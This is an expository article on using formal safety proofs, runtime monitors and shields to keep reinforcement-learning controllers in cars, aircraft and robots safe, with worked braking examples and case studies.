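# When verified safety properties suffice for learning in cyber-physical systems, and when simulation is still needed

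## What it means to verify a machine that learns

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, is a machine whose software senses and moves physical things. At each step, the software reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to a motor or a brake. Between steps, the machine keeps moving under forces that no program controls. The usual mathematical model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete steps for the program with differential equations for the motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) treats hybrid systems as the basis of all models of cyber-physical systems.

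Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. In a learning machine, an algorithm finds that rule, called the policy. Reinforcement learning finds it by trial and error. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes how the algorithm tries actions, observes how a sequence of them turns out, and makes the actions with good outcomes more likely. The method needs very little prior knowledge of the machine, only a way to act and to observe the result reliably. This makes it attractive, but it causes trouble on hardware, because an algorithm that starts without that knowledge has to visit bad states to find out that they are bad.

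*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that practised household tasks on real robots by writing and revising its own control programs. The agent added a good check, for clear space before every turn of the base, but only after the robot had hit a cabinet. Learning from a collision may be acceptable when a robot hits a cabinet, but it is not acceptable when a car could hit a pedestrian.

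Learning on hardware works when breakage is cheap to repair. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot for this purpose, with a 3D-printed body and legs. It learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience. Even so, they warn that the cheaper of two motor options is more prone to wear and overheating. A recovery controller that steps in during training can reduce the damage, but only if it is competent. In the simulated experiments of *SafeExplorer* (2026), recovery controllers below a certain level of skill led to roughly three times as many falls as a standard learning algorithm had without them.

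A second danger comes after training, when the policy reaches a state it never visited. More training cannot remove this danger entirely, because the states of a physical system form a continuum. As Platzer points out, even an endless list of experiments would therefore not try every action in every state. Some other kind of argument has to establish safety in the untested states.

### A proof about a braking vehicle

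Consider a vehicle driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its controller needs a reaction time T before the brakes act, and the brakes then slow the vehicle at a rate B. During the reaction time the vehicle covers a distance vT, and while braking it covers v²/(2B). It stops short of the obstacle if the gap d at the start satisfies

d > vT + v²/(2B).

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 8 m/s², the distances travelled before and during braking are 2 m and 6.25 m, so the gap must exceed 8.25 m. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves safety under a more general condition, for robots that steer and may accelerate until their controller next runs. When the acceleration is zero, the stopping distance in that condition reduces to the one above.

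The model consists of the equations of motion and the assumptions about T and B. The safety property is a formal statement that the system never enters certain states, here that the gap never falls to zero. Choosing the property takes some care. Mitsch and colleagues proved a property called passive safety, which requires only that the robot hits nothing while it is moving. A robot that stops in the path of a moving obstacle without leaving it room to brake still satisfies passive safety. To rule out that case, they also proved a stricter property that requires the robot to leave the obstacle room to stop as well.

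The proof itself rests on an invariant: a condition that holds at the start, that every step of the motion preserves, and that implies the safety property. For the vehicle, let τ be the part of the reaction time still to run, and define a margin

m = d − vτ − v²/(2B).

While the controller is reacting, v is constant. The gap d and the term vτ both shrink at v metres per second, so m does not change. Once the brakes act, τ is zero. The gap still shrinks at rate v, and v²/(2B) shrinks at rate v·B/B = v, so m still does not change. A margin that starts positive therefore stays positive until the vehicle stands still. The two subtracted terms are never negative, so the gap is always at least m, and the vehicle never touches the obstacle.

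In a few lines of algebra, the argument covers every positive v, T and B and every instant of every stop, which is more states than anyone could enumerate. It does so without testing particular speeds or solving the equations of motion. Platzer describes a logic in which a computer can check proofs of this kind, using a theorem prover called KeYmaera X.

### All runs of a model, or one run at a time

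A simulator computes individual runs of a system, each from one starting state and one history of disturbances. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) defines the reachable set as all the states the model can enter from any permitted starting state under any permitted disturbance.

Suppose the vehicle begins braking 10 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and its deceleration may be anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s². A simulation at 7 m/s² ends with the vehicle 2.86 m short of the obstacle, and each simulation with another value gives one more stopping position. The reachable set of stopping positions is the whole interval from 1.67 m to 3.75 m short, which can be found with two calculations, one at each end of the braking range. Most systems need more than that. The algorithms that Maler explains carry an entire set of states forward one time step at a time, which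 takes much more computation than a single simulation but covers uncountably many of them.

In this sense, a proof is stronger than a simulation. Mitsch and colleagues point out that testing and simulation can find bugs but cannot show that there are none, because both establish correctness only for the scenarios someone tried.

Simulation can often handle systems that are too large to verify, a major advantage that the vehicle example doesn't show because its physics is so simple. Verification has to consider every possible execution, so it often scales badly to large problems, as *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, a survey of the alternatives, observes. The methods it covers only need to sample the system. Reachability methods also usually need the differential equations in explicit symbolic form, whereas most large simulators consist of block diagrams or big custom code bases,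 as *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) points out. Current simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. In practice, engineers often have to choose between verifying every run of a small model and simulating a sample of runs of a much more detailed one.

Neither the model used in a proof nor a simulator fully matches the real machine. The braking proof leaves out tyres, slopes and the weight of passengers. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many comparable omissions in simulators. Most simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, and few model the battery, although a drop in its voltage under load reduces the force the motors can deliver.

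### What has to be true of the world

A typical safety theorem in Platzer's logic has the form P → [α]Q. It states that if condition P holds at the start, then property Q holds after every run of the hybrid system α. Here α is a model, and nothing in the formula refers to a physical object. Platzer points out that if a verified model of a bouncing ball is renamed from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx, the proof still succeeds when it is run again, but it doesn't make any car safer.

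Let M be the set of behaviours that the model allows, S the set that satisfies the safety property, and H the set that the hardware will produce in use. The proof establishes that M lies inside S, but the engineer wants to know that H lies inside S. That follows if H lies inside M, which is a claim about brakes, roads and sensors that mathematics alone cannot settle. Whether verified safety properties suffice for a learning machine depends on whether this claim is true.

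A valid safety proof does not prevent a collision if its assumptions fail. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s keeps a gap of about 8.25 m to an obstacle, which a correct proof shows is enough if the brakes deliver 8 m/s². On a wet road they deliver only 6 m/s². The vehicle has 6.25 m left after the reaction time, and it hits the obstacle at 5 m/s.

The inclusion of H in M is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Brakes that achieve 9 m/s² depart from a model with B fixed at 8, but the vehicle just stops earlier. Similarly, the proof that Platzer's ball never rises above its starting height assumes that it loses no energy when it bounces. This is false of every real ball, yet real balls do stay below their starting height. A false assumption removes the guarantee, but whether it also leads to harm depends on the direction of the error. A good model errs in the harmless direction, as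 does the one Mitsch and colleagues build, which underestimates what the robot can do and overestimates what obstacles can do.

Containment is a separate question from how many safety properties a system has. A verified system may have very few. Mitsch and colleagues needed four notions of safety for their ground robots, and the braking vehicle needs one. A short list is not a weakness in itself. Adding properties would not have helped on the wet road, because any property proved with the same value of B would have failed to apply for the same reason.

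The number of possible behaviours also matters little. If braking can take any value from 6 to 8 m/s², there are infinitely many possible vehicles, but stopping distance only falls as braking improves, so a proof for 6 m/s² covers them all. That proof requires a gap of 10.33 m, whereas 8.25 m would be enough at 8 m/s². An engineer who cannot settle on one form of the equations can have the system choose actions that are safe under several candidate models at once, as in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019).

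The proof is useful only if someone can put a tight enough bound on the behaviours. If ice might reduce braking to as little as 1 m/s², the required gap at 10 m/s grows to 52 m. The proof still holds, but a vehicle that keeps this gap will hardly move in city traffic. If braking has no positive lower limit, no gap is large enough.

A proof can cover unpredictable behaviour if that behaviour has a bound. In their proof of passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way, provided they stay below a known top speed. Sensing errors are harder to bound. If a distance sensor is off by at most half a metre, the required gap grows by half a metre. But if a camera system fails to register the obstacle, the controller has no measured gap to compare with the required one, so a larger margin doesn't help. Platzer acknowledges that proof can eliminate safety-relevant errors in the control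 decisions only on the assumption that sensor errors stay within bounds, and he regards justifying those bounds as the real remaining challenge.

### Two uses of a simulator

Even where the assumptions hold, a safety proof doesn't ensure that the learner performs its task well. A parked car satisfies the braking condition but makes no progress. Fulton and Platzer note that verified models deal only with safety and often allow several actions in each state. Choosing well among those actions is a task for reinforcement learning, and runtime monitors and shields can keep the learner within the proved limits as it chooses. The learner may still need millions of attempts to perform well, and these are more practical to run in a simulator. A machine could therefore need simulation for training but not as evidence of safety.

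A training simulator is good enough if the policy trained in it works on the hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that the simulator need not copy reality exactly, because a policy can be robust to the differences. Domain randomisation aims for this robustness by varying the simulator's physical parameters during training. Safety evidence, by contrast, has to be true of the hardware, including its rare failures. Training usually maximises the expected total reward, which is an average over many runs. A policy that crashes once in ten thousand runs can score almost as well as one that never crashes, even though only the second satisfies the safety property.

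Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can achieve excellent results in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator. This is another problem with using one simulator for both training and safety testing, because the same errors help the policy pass the tests. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a case in which the researchers caught the fault by looking at the learned behavior. They had rewarded a simulated humanoid for bracing with its arms as it fell, and it learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which they judged likely to break a real robot's joints. If the simulator does not model joint breakage, repeating the test will not reveal this problem.

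## Turning a proof into limits on a learning controller

The proof for the braking vehicle covers one fixed rule: carry on for the reaction time, then brake. A learning controller may choose between braking, coasting and accelerating several times a second, and training keeps changing what it does in a given state. A proof can still cover such a controller if it establishes which actions are safe in each state and leaves the choice among them open. These safe actions form the control envelope. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) recommends making the envelope as wide as possible, because one proof then covers a whole family of controllers.

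### One formula for many controllers

An engineer begins by writing the machine down as a hybrid program, a short program whose steps can be differential equations as well as ordinary assignments and tests. This program takes the place of α in the form P → [α]Q from Platzer's logic, which is called differential dynamic logic. For a machine with a controller, the program is a loop, and the formula becomes

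initial condition → [(control; physics)*] safe.

The semicolon means the physics runs after the control step, and the star means the pair may repeat any number of times. The square brackets again mean "after every run", so the formula covers any number of repetitions and every option the control step allows.

In the vehicle's program, d is the gap, v the speed and a the acceleration. The controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the action it picks stays in force until it runs again, so T plays the part of the reaction time. The control step offers three options:

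- brake at rate B, in any state;
- coast, if d > vT + v²/(2B);
- accelerate at rate A, if d > v²/(2B) + (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2).

The physics step can last any length of time up to T, during which the gap d shrinks at rate v and the speed v changes at rate a. "Safe" means d > 0. The initial condition is d > v²/(2B), so the vehicle could stop in time if it braked at once.

The condition for accelerating comes from following the vehicle through one control period. In T seconds it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. It then needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. Adding the two distances and expanding the square gives the expression in the list. At 10 m/s, with a period of 0.2 s, braking of 8 m/s² and acceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 2.04 m, reaches 10.4 m/s and needs another 6.76 m to stop. The required gap is 8.80 m, compared with 8.25 m for coasting.

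The proof uses the invariant d > v²/(2B), which holds at the start and implies that the gap is positive. The remaining step is to show that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, whichever option the controller takes. If the vehicle brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. If it coasts or accelerates, the condition attached to that option ensures that enough gap is left after T seconds, and more is left if the period ends earlier. Since each pass preserves the invariant, the result holds for a trip of any length. Tools that track a neural network and its physics forward through time give much shorter guarantees. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) puts their usual horizon at seconds rather than minutes or hours.

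A proof of this kind can also succeed vacuously. The square brackets cover only the runs that exist in the model, so if time cannot advance from some state, there is no later motion that could violate the property. This happens when a vehicle is stopped with its brakes on and the model forbids negative speeds but keeps the deceleration at B. Prebet and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a step that sets the acceleration to zero when a car stops.

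### From the formula to runtime checks

The hybrid program contains no neural network and simplifies the physics. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) connects the program to a running machine by turning the proved formula into arithmetic conditions that a computer can check many times a second.

They first explain why two simpler checks are inadequate. Checking that the gap is positive detects a problem only when the vehicle has already crashed. Checking the invariant is also too late, because once d falls below v²/(2B), even full braking cannot prevent a collision. The check has to catch an action that could break the invariant before the action reaches the motor.

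ModelPlex starts by asking whether the model can explain an observed step. Let x stand for the state before the step and x⁺ for the state after it. The formula

⟨(control; physics)*⟩ (x = x⁺)

uses angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run". It is true exactly when some run of the model leads from x to x⁺. If every observed step satisfies it, the machine's whole history is a run of the model, and the safety proof applies to that history.

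A vehicle's computer could not easily evaluate this formula, because it contains a loop, open choices and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It replaces the loop with a single pass, replaces the differential equations with their solutions, and eliminates the variables that stand for unknown choices. It also discards any condition it can prove is always true. The monitor is the arithmetic that remains, which covers the parts of the proof that depend on what the machine is doing at the time. Each simplification may make the condition stricter but never looser, so a monitor can raise a false alarm but cannot accept a step that the model rules out.

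When the prover applies this procedure to the control step alone, the result is the controller monitor. For the vehicle, the chosen acceleration must be −B, or 0 with the coasting condition satisfied, or A with the accelerating condition satisfied. The whole loop yields the model monitor, which also compares the motion with the physics. If t is the time since the last control decision, it requires

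v⁺ = v + at,  d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2,  0 ≤ t ≤ T.

No real vehicle satisfies these equations exactly, because clocks drift and sensors are noisy. Mitsch and Platzer allow some slack around the predicted values, since an exact monitor would trigger the fallback too often.

Even with the right amount of slack, a model monitor can detect a departure only after it has happened. In the wet-road example, the vehicle's brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8. After 0.2 s of braking from 10 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 8.4 m/s, but the speedometer reads 8.8. The monitor correctly detects the mismatch, but by then the vehicle is too close to stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. Before an action takes effect, it checks whether any departure from the model within a stated bound could break the invariant before the controller runs again. They stress that the bound is necessary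 because no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

### Overriding and shielding

The simplest use of the controller monitor is as a switch. If the learner's action passes, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over, which for the vehicle means full braking. Mitsch relates this arrangement to Simplex, an older design that pairs an unverified controller with a simple trusted one, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*. The switch is also software and could contain errors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* by generating the executable code and its monitors together with machine-checked proofs, and they tried the result on commodity robot hardware.

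Full braking is often harsher than safety requires. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 8.5 m from the obstacle, and the learner outputs a command to accelerate.

| Action | Gap needed at 10 m/s | Safe at 8.5 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 6.25 m | yes |
| Coast | 8.25 m | yes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 8.80 m | no |

An override would brake, but a shield only rules out acceleration and lets the learner choose between coasting and braking. If the learner coasts, the gap after 0.2 s is 6.5 m. Only braking is then safe, and the vehicle stops with 0.25 m of the gap left. Without the shield, the vehicle would have accelerated to 10.4 m/s with 6.46 m left, and even full braking would have ended in a collision at about 2.2 m/s.

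In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer built a shield of this kind, called Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the shield runs the model monitor on the last observed transition. If the transition fits the model, the learner may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. If it doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action. The machine then acts, and the learner updates its policy from the outcome. They proved that if the environment always fits the model, every state the learner visits is safe, both during training and afterwards. The theorem holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm, because the shield doesn't depend on how the algorithm works.

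They tested the idea on a simulated car following another, using a simple algorithm that stores the expected reward of every action in every state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The policy trained without the shield crashed from 10,492 of them, and the shielded one from none. However, the shielded policy was poor at following. It dropped so far behind that it lost the leading car in 12,375 cases and followed steadily in only 473, compared with 72 for the unshielded policy.

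Fulton and Platzer's rule for a failed model monitor is more debatable. They lift the restriction on the learner's actions because the proof no longer justifies it, whereas Mitsch and Platzer trigger a fail-safe action. The rule worked well in a second experiment, where the gap between the cars jumped by two units in 5% of steps. After the same amount of training, the shielded policy crashed from five starting states and the unshielded one from 10,561. But the rule would also let a learner on a wet road accelerate towards the obstacle, when braking is plainly better even if it is too weak to prevent a collision. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes, which reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when the gap jumped in half of all steps.

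A monitor can speed up learning as well as restrict it. As Platzer explains, a learner that crashes has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the crash, whereas the monitor identifies the unsafe action immediately. Mitsch proposes turning the monitor into a number that measures how far an action is from being unsafe, and adding this to the reward. A learner trained this way should need fewer interventions later. Platzer still recommends keeping the monitors after training, because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

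### Barrier functions and other filters

Control engineers often filter a learner's actions with a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is positive while the machine is safe. The filter allows only actions that keep h from falling faster than αh, where α is a positive constant the engineer picks. This limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. At each step, the filter finds the allowed action closest to the one the learner proposed.

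For the vehicle, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2B), the same quantity that the invariant keeps positive. It changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B), so the rule becomes

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and 8.5 m from the obstacle, h is 2.25 m. If α is 1 per second, the vehicle must brake at 6.2 m/s² or more. If α is 5 per second, it may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The filter can therefore make small corrections across a continuous range of actions, whereas the three-option envelope offers only a few settings.

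The rule assumes, however, that the controller can correct itself at every instant. If it instead holds an acceleration of 1 m/s² for 0.2 s, the gap falls to 6.48 m and the speed rises to 10.2 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 6.50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. An engineer can fix this by using a smaller α or adding a margin for the delay. The hybrid program includes the delay from the start, and the proof would fail if the conditions ignored it.

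Some filters compute reachable sets while the machine is running. Mitsch points out that this takes a lot of computation, most of which ModelPlex does in advance. Others need no model of the physics, but they can learn their rules only from actions that turned out to be catastrophic.

### Proving that a network never needs correcting

A controller monitor can also serve as a specification for the neural network itself. Teuber and colleagues call their version of this approach VerSAILLE. They ask whether the network satisfies

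invariant → controller monitor

for every possible input. For the vehicle, this means that in every state with d > v²/(2B), the network must output an action that the envelope permits. A verification program searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but leads to a forbidden action. If it can establish that there is none, the network inherits the safety proof, again for unlimited time. The search does not have to simulate any motion, because the proof in differential dynamic logic has already dealt with the physics. It can also ignore states outside the invariant, from which the proof never promised safety.

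A network that passes needs no controller monitor or fallback at runtime, but the physics must still match the model.

The main difficulty is that stopping distances contain squares, whereas the standard tools for verifying networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight segments, run a linear tool on the pieces, and check every apparent counterexample against the exact condition. They applied the method to eight networks, each with 270 neurons, that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two of the networks safe, excluding the output that means no advice is needed. The other six were unsafe. In one counterexample, a pilot who has already been told to climb is told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide.

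Those were the largest networks they had verified, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Within that range, the method can find faults that ordinary testing misses. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

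### A car on a simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues applied all three techniques to a case study that the ABZ 2025 conference set for formal methods researchers. The organisers supplied a written specification of a highway driving task, the highway-env simulator and some trained networks.

The proof covers a car on a straight single lane with one other car, either ahead or behind. Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit. The other car may brake or accelerate at any time, within its physical limits. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds. Its brakes may deliver less than their full force, but always deliver at least a known minimum.

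When the other car is ahead, the proof compares where the two cars would stop if the controlled car braked at its guaranteed minimum and the other at its maximum. Suppose both are travelling at 30 m/s, the controlled car is guaranteed at least 4 m/s² of braking, and the car ahead can brake at up to 5 m/s². Their stopping distances are 112.5 m and 90 m, so the controlled car needs a gap of more than 22.5 m, before any allowance for reaction time. Using KeYmaera X, Prebet and colleagues proved that the cars never collide, for all values of the parameters and for trips of any length, as long as a crash is still avoidable at the start.

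The supplied networks did not match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions were to brake, idle or accelerate directly.

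The verifier found 14,917 regions of the input space in which this network could choose an unsafe action. Starting the simulator from sample points in those regions produced 538 crashes with ordinary simulated traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The car could have avoided every crash by braking. Prebet and colleagues trace the fault to the training. The simulated traffic followed a model designed for studying congestion, in which drivers seldom brake hard. The simulator always gave the car its full braking force and seems to have started each run from a narrow range of situations.

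Monitoring made even this network usable. In 1,000 runs with a hard-braking car ahead, the network alone crashed 99.6% of the time. It never crashed with either a shield or a fallback that overrode unsafe actions. Both also raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

They then tried to train a better network. Most of its training runs started in states from which the car could still avoid a crash, and emergency stops were far more frequent. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking car ahead, but this was little evidence that it was safe. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. These counts don't mean it was worse than the first network, because its verification also covered scenes with up to five cars.

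A small number of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could from a state in which braking should have been enough. These crashes occurred because the simulator treats speed as constant within each time step, which overestimates braking distance. At ten steps a second, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 10 m/s takes 6.76 m to stop, instead of 6.25 m. With finer steps, these spurious crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

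Prebet and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the model-to-simulation gap, and it also affected the shield. The simulated cars departed from the model so often that a strict model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. The team instead used a looser check that the current state satisfied the invariant, and had to widen the permitted speeds because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. The absence of crashes with the shield is therefore a test result, not a direct consequence of the theorem. The team used the written specification to decide whether to correct the model or the simulator, but they note that many projects have no such document and that the model can be the one that is wrong. They did not compare the model or the simulator with a real car.

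### What the guarantee needs

The monitors use measured values, so a faulty sensor can make them miss a danger, and the model monitor may not detect the fault. If the distance sensor always reads 1 m too high, it reports a true gap of 7.5 m as 8.5 m, and the shield lets the vehicle coast. After 0.2 s the true gap is 5.5 m, which is less than the 6.25 m needed to stop, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. The model monitor raises no alarm because it checks only how the gap changes, and a constant error does not affect that change.

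A late decision can have the same effect. If the sensor is accurate but the computer stalls and the vehicle coasts for 0.3 s, a gap of 8.5 m again shrinks to 5.5 m. The model monitor would detect that t had exceeded T, but only afterwards. T therefore has to cover the longest possible delay, including the time needed for sensing, computation and building up brake force. The controller doesn't have to run at regular intervals, and running it more often than every T seconds does no harm.

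The shield also needs at least one safe action to allow. Fulton and Platzer's practical algorithm assumes that at least one action always passes the controller monitor. In their more general mathematical treatment, the learning process ends if none does, but a real vehicle would keep moving. For the vehicle facing a stationary obstacle, braking is safe in every state that satisfies the invariant. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead while the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, however, the invariant is immediately false and no action will help. The vehicle can rule this out only by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance known to be clear.

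A fallback is harder to find in traffic. In the highway proof, the controlled car's fallback is to brake if the other car is ahead and to accelerate if it is behind. A car with one vehicle close in front and another close behind cannot do both, and a proof for one other car does not show which it should do. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its control envelope has to contain a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe while it continues to fly.

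## Covering uncertainty with a finite set of verified models

A shield built on one model protects a learner only while the system fits that model. Often an engineer has several candidate models and cannot tell in advance which one applies. For example, the brakes may be new or worn, and a pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step into the road. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 paper on off-model reinforcement learning introduced model update learning for this situation. The engineer proves safety for each candidate model. The learner may take only actions that are safe under all remaining candidates, and it discards any candidate that an observation contradicts.

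### Staying safe under every remaining model

Every model in the set has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. Let M be the set of models that remain, s the previous state, a the last action and s⁺ the current state. At each control step, the algorithm:

1. removes from M every model whose model monitor rejects the transition from s to s⁺ under a;
2. finds the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the models still in M;
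3. lets the learner choose one of these actions, and carries it out;
4. gives the learner the new state and the reward, from which it updates its policy.

Removing a model never shrinks the set of allowed actions, because each action then has one fewer monitor to pass. The learner's choices are restricted at first, and more actions may be allowed as evidence rules out models.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the learner visits only safe states if the initial set of models contains an accurate one. A model is accurate in this sense if it allows every transition the machine makes. It may allow others too, so a model in which braking varies between 6 and 8 m/s² is accurate for brakes that always deliver 7 m/s².

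The proof proceeds by induction on the steps of the run. Suppose the accurate model is still in M and the current state is safe. Any action the learner can take has passed the accurate model's controller monitor. The machine responds as the accurate model allows, so that model's safety proof shows that the next state is safe. The model monitor for the accurate model also accepts the transition, so the algorithm keeps the model in M without having to identify it as the accurate one, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

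The argument fails if the initial set contains no accurate model. Platzer remarks that no realistic method could make the system safe if all the assumptions are completely wrong.

The proof also assumes that the accurate model's monitor never raises a false alarm. A false alarm would permanently remove that model and void the guarantee. The engineer therefore has to check that ModelPlex has not made the monitor stricter than the model, and leave enough slack for sensor errors.

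At least one action must also pass every remaining controller monitor, which is harder to ensure with several models than with one. If an approaching aircraft might either climb or descend, the only safe response in each case may be to do the opposite, and then no action passes the monitors for both models.

Finding behaviour that works for every model in a set can take a lot of computation. *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) deals with finite-state models in which actions have random outcomes. Finding a separate successful policy for each model takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one policy succeeds in all of them is NP-complete, so known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Model update learning can change its behaviour after removing a model, so it doesn't need one fixed policy, but until then its actions have to work for every model in the set.

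According to the 2024 survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the best policy for a finite set of such models generally must depend on past observations as well as the current state. In model update learning, the set M stores part of that history, so coasting at the same gap and speed may be ruled out early in a run and permitted later.

### A vehicle with unknown brakes

In the earlier example, a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, with a control period of 0.2 s. Its controller can command up to 8 m/s² of braking, but the brakes deliver a fraction of each command, called the gain. The engineer believes the gain is 1, 0.6 or 0.25, and proves the vehicle safe for each value. The table also includes a gain of 0.125, which the engineer did not foresee. The last column gives the speed after a gentle test brake, in which the controller commands 2 m/s² for one period.

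| Gain | Full braking | Gap needed to coast | Speed after test brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m/s² | 8.25 m | 9.60 m/s |
| 0.6 | 4.8 m/s² | 12.4 m | 9.76 m/s |
| 0.25 | 2 m/s² | 27 m | 9.90 m/s |
| 0.125 (not in the set) | 1 m/s² | 52 m | 9.95 m/s |

With all three models in the set, the vehicle may coast only if the gap exceeds 27 m. Suppose the gap is 30 m and the true gain is 0.6. Coasting is safe under every model, and gentle braking leaves even more room, so the vehicle can safely carry out the test. Its speed falls to 9.76 m/s, which contradicts the models with gains of 1 and 0.25. Under the remaining model, a vehicle at this speed needs a gap of only 11.9 m to coast, compared with 25.8 m without the test.

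Sensor errors make the test less decisive. The predicted speeds for gains of 0.6 and 0.25 differ by 0.14 m/s, so a reading can fit both models unless the monitors' slack is below 0.07 m/s. Setting the slack too low may remove the accurate model from the set. A wrong model may remain if the slack is too high, but this only causes extra caution as long as the accurate model is also in the set.

Now suppose the true gain is 0.125, so no proof in the set applies to the vehicle. The test slows it to 9.95 m/s, and a monitor with 0.06 m/s of slack accepts this as a gain of 0.25. The vehicle keeps coasting and begins full braking about 25 m from the obstacle. After 0.2 s the monitor detects that the brakes are too weak, but the vehicle needs about 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at roughly 7 m/s.

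An exact monitor and an earlier test would have prevented the crash. A test at 60 m would have contradicted every model while the vehicle still had 58 m to stop. The controller would then have needed a rule for an empty set of models. In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, as written, an empty set permits every action because no controller monitor remains to reject any. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests turning to an unverified model at this point, but only as a last resort. For a vehicle facing an obstacle, full braking is the obvious choice.

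### Choosing actions that tell the models apart

Coasting provides no information about a vehicle's brakes, because all three models predict the same motion. Fulton and Platzer therefore added an active version of the algorithm. It compares the models' predictions and, with a fixed probability at each step, chooses an action that would rule out a model. The action must still pass every controller monitor.

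The probability of having removed a given wrong model provably tends to 1 if, in every state, some action is safe under all the models and also distinguishes the wrong model from the accurate one. If the algorithm takes such an action with probability 0.1 at each step, a single wrong model has about a 0.5% chance of remaining after 50 steps. If the condition holds for every wrong model, eventually only the accurate one remains. The safety theorem does not need this condition, but without it the vehicle may stay cautious forever.

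Removing a model at every opportunity does not guarantee convergence. Fulton and Platzer give a counterexample with a single variable, x. In the three candidate models, x stays constant, grows at 5 per second, or grows at a rate equal to its own value. The controller can set x to 1 only at the start. If it sets x to 0 instead and x stays there, that rules out growth at 5 per second. But x would stay at 0 under both of the other models, so no later observation can separate them. Setting x to 1 at the start would have separated all three.

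Safe distinguishing actions can be hard to find on a real road. In the braking example, the gain scales every command equally, so a gentle test reveals how well the vehicle can brake in an emergency. With tyres, however, the deceleration follows the command only until they run out of grip. If that limit might be 8, 4.8 or 2 m/s², a command of 1.5 m/s² produces the same motion in all three cases. The vehicle has to attempt more than 2 m/s² to rule out the lowest limit, and more than 4.8 m/s² to rule out the middle one.

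*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that available friction can generally be observed only at the limits of grip. Tyres slip slightly even under gentle braking, and how much they slip for a given force varies with the road surface. But estimates based on this relationship tend to be noisy, and the relationship does not always correspond to the available friction.

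Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, simulated an estimator that relied on the driver's ordinary inputs. It soon tracked the friction in use, but its range for the maximum friction never narrowed. They propose varying the torque at the wheels so that the tyres use more friction while the car as a whole still follows the driver's commands, and they demonstrated this on a simulated car. They reject periodic hard braking as a test because it would be unacceptable in normal driving.

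Gentle driving provides some useful evidence about friction. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates friction as the highest traction observed without slip. If the car never approaches its limits, this estimate is only a lower bound, but that is enough for a braking proof. The car can rely on any deceleration it has already achieved without slipping, as long as the road stays the same.

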